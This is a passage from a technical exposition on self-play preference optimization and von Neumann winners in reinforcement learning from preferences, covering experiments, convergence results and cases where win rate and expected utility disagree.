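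The theoretical version of SPO is also far from practical for long episodes. It updates the action probabilities separately for every possible history, and after $T$ iterations its error is at most $8H\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{A}|/T}$. With ten steps and five actions, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about a million iterations. Each iteration uses exact average win rates, which a learner would have to estimate from many trajectories.

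The practical version keeps a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100, and compares each new trajectory with all of them. It divides the new trajectory's win rate equally among its steps and passes these rewards to an ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Every training episode therefore needs new comparisons, whereas P2R needs none once it has learned the utility. Swamy and colleagues designed the method for cases where comparisons are easy to obtain, for example when a trained preference model makes them.

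### Tests of self-play

Swamy and colleagues used simulated preferences to compare SPO with a reward model that they kept retraining on new comparisons. When the combined preferences of three groups of raters formed a cycle over three options, SPO found almost exactly the right mixture of the three. The reward model usually led to a policy that always chose the same option.

In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane. The preferences between directions formed a circle, so no direction was best, but ending further from the centre was better. Over training, the robot's final positions traced out full circles, as the von Neumann winner would require on average. At any one time, though, the policy favoured a particular direction.

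When the simulated rater always preferred the trajectory with more reward, SPO matched or outperformed the reward model, even though a utility existed. When the rater sometimes gave the wrong answer at random, SPO did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others. Swamy and colleagues attribute the worse results to SPO being unable to average out noise over many comparisons, as the reward model can.

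In the last test, the goal was to earn as much reward as possible while limiting how much the robot earned in the final quarter of the episode. SPO learned to take advantage of the first three quarters, but training with the reward model often failed to produce this behaviour. The comparison favoured SPO, because the reward model scored single steps and could not represent a rule about the whole episode. A model that scored complete trajectories might have done better.

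One motivation for SPO was that a learned reward can lead a policy to ignore half of the population. The von Neumann winner does not necessarily prevent this. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers and 49 percent prefer the other, the winner always gives the first. If the split is exactly even, every mixture of the two answers is a winner, including always giving just one of them.

### From the average policy to the last one

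SPO's guarantee covers the mixture of all its policies, but its practical version returns only one, chosen on validation data. When the preferences form a cycle, that policy may lose badly to another. Storing thousands of large neural networks to play the mixture is impractical, so later work has looked for algorithms whose latest policy approaches an equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general way to obtain such algorithms from ones that converge only on average. In one of its results, the error after $T$ rounds is of order $1/T$, up to a logarithmic factor.

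Researchers working on language models often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before training. The penalty makes convergence easier but changes the goal, because the equilibrium of the penalised game is generally not the von Neumann winner. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves that the error of its latest policy shrinks by a constant factor per iteration in such games. The proof covers policies with a separate parameter for each response, not neural networks. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play may need a strong penalty to converge, because the opponent changes with every update. Its algorithm, Nash Prox, solves a series of games with a stronger penalty, so the penalty in the original game does not need to be strong.

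Without the penalty, the latest policy may not converge. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) acknowledges that its version of self-play has this limitation, but the method improves the bound on the duality gap.

Self-play also struggles to explore. A response that the current policy almost never produces is almost never compared with others, so the learner may not learn that it is good. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a counterexample with one prompt and three responses to show that repeatedly optimising against the current policy is not enough for efficient exploration.

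### When win rate and utility disagree

Swamy and colleagues state that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy whenever a reward explains the preferences. Wang and colleagues add that the transitions must be deterministic. Some policy then always produces the best trajectory, which wins at least half of its comparisons with any other trajectory. If transitions are random, the policy with the highest expected reward may not be the von Neumann winner.

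The three-state example that showed why the link must be known also shows this conflict. Action $a$ leads randomly to either the best or the worst state, while action $b$ always leads to the middle state. Action $a$ is the von Neumann winner because it beats $b$ with probability 0.505, but under the logistic link its expected utility is 0.024 lower than $b$'s.

The difference can be much larger when an action has rare but serious consequences. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that is 0.5 better than the usual route in 90 percent of trips. In the other 10 percent, the robot breaks something and the shortcut is 10 worse. Under a logistic link, the shortcut wins $0.9\times0.622 \approx 56$ percent of comparisons, although its expected utility is 0.55 lower. Making the accident a hundred times worse would leave the win rate at 56 percent, because a trip with an accident already loses almost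 every comparison. P2R with the usual route as its reference could detect the problem, but it would have to measure the win rate of trips with an accident, which is about 1 in 22,000.
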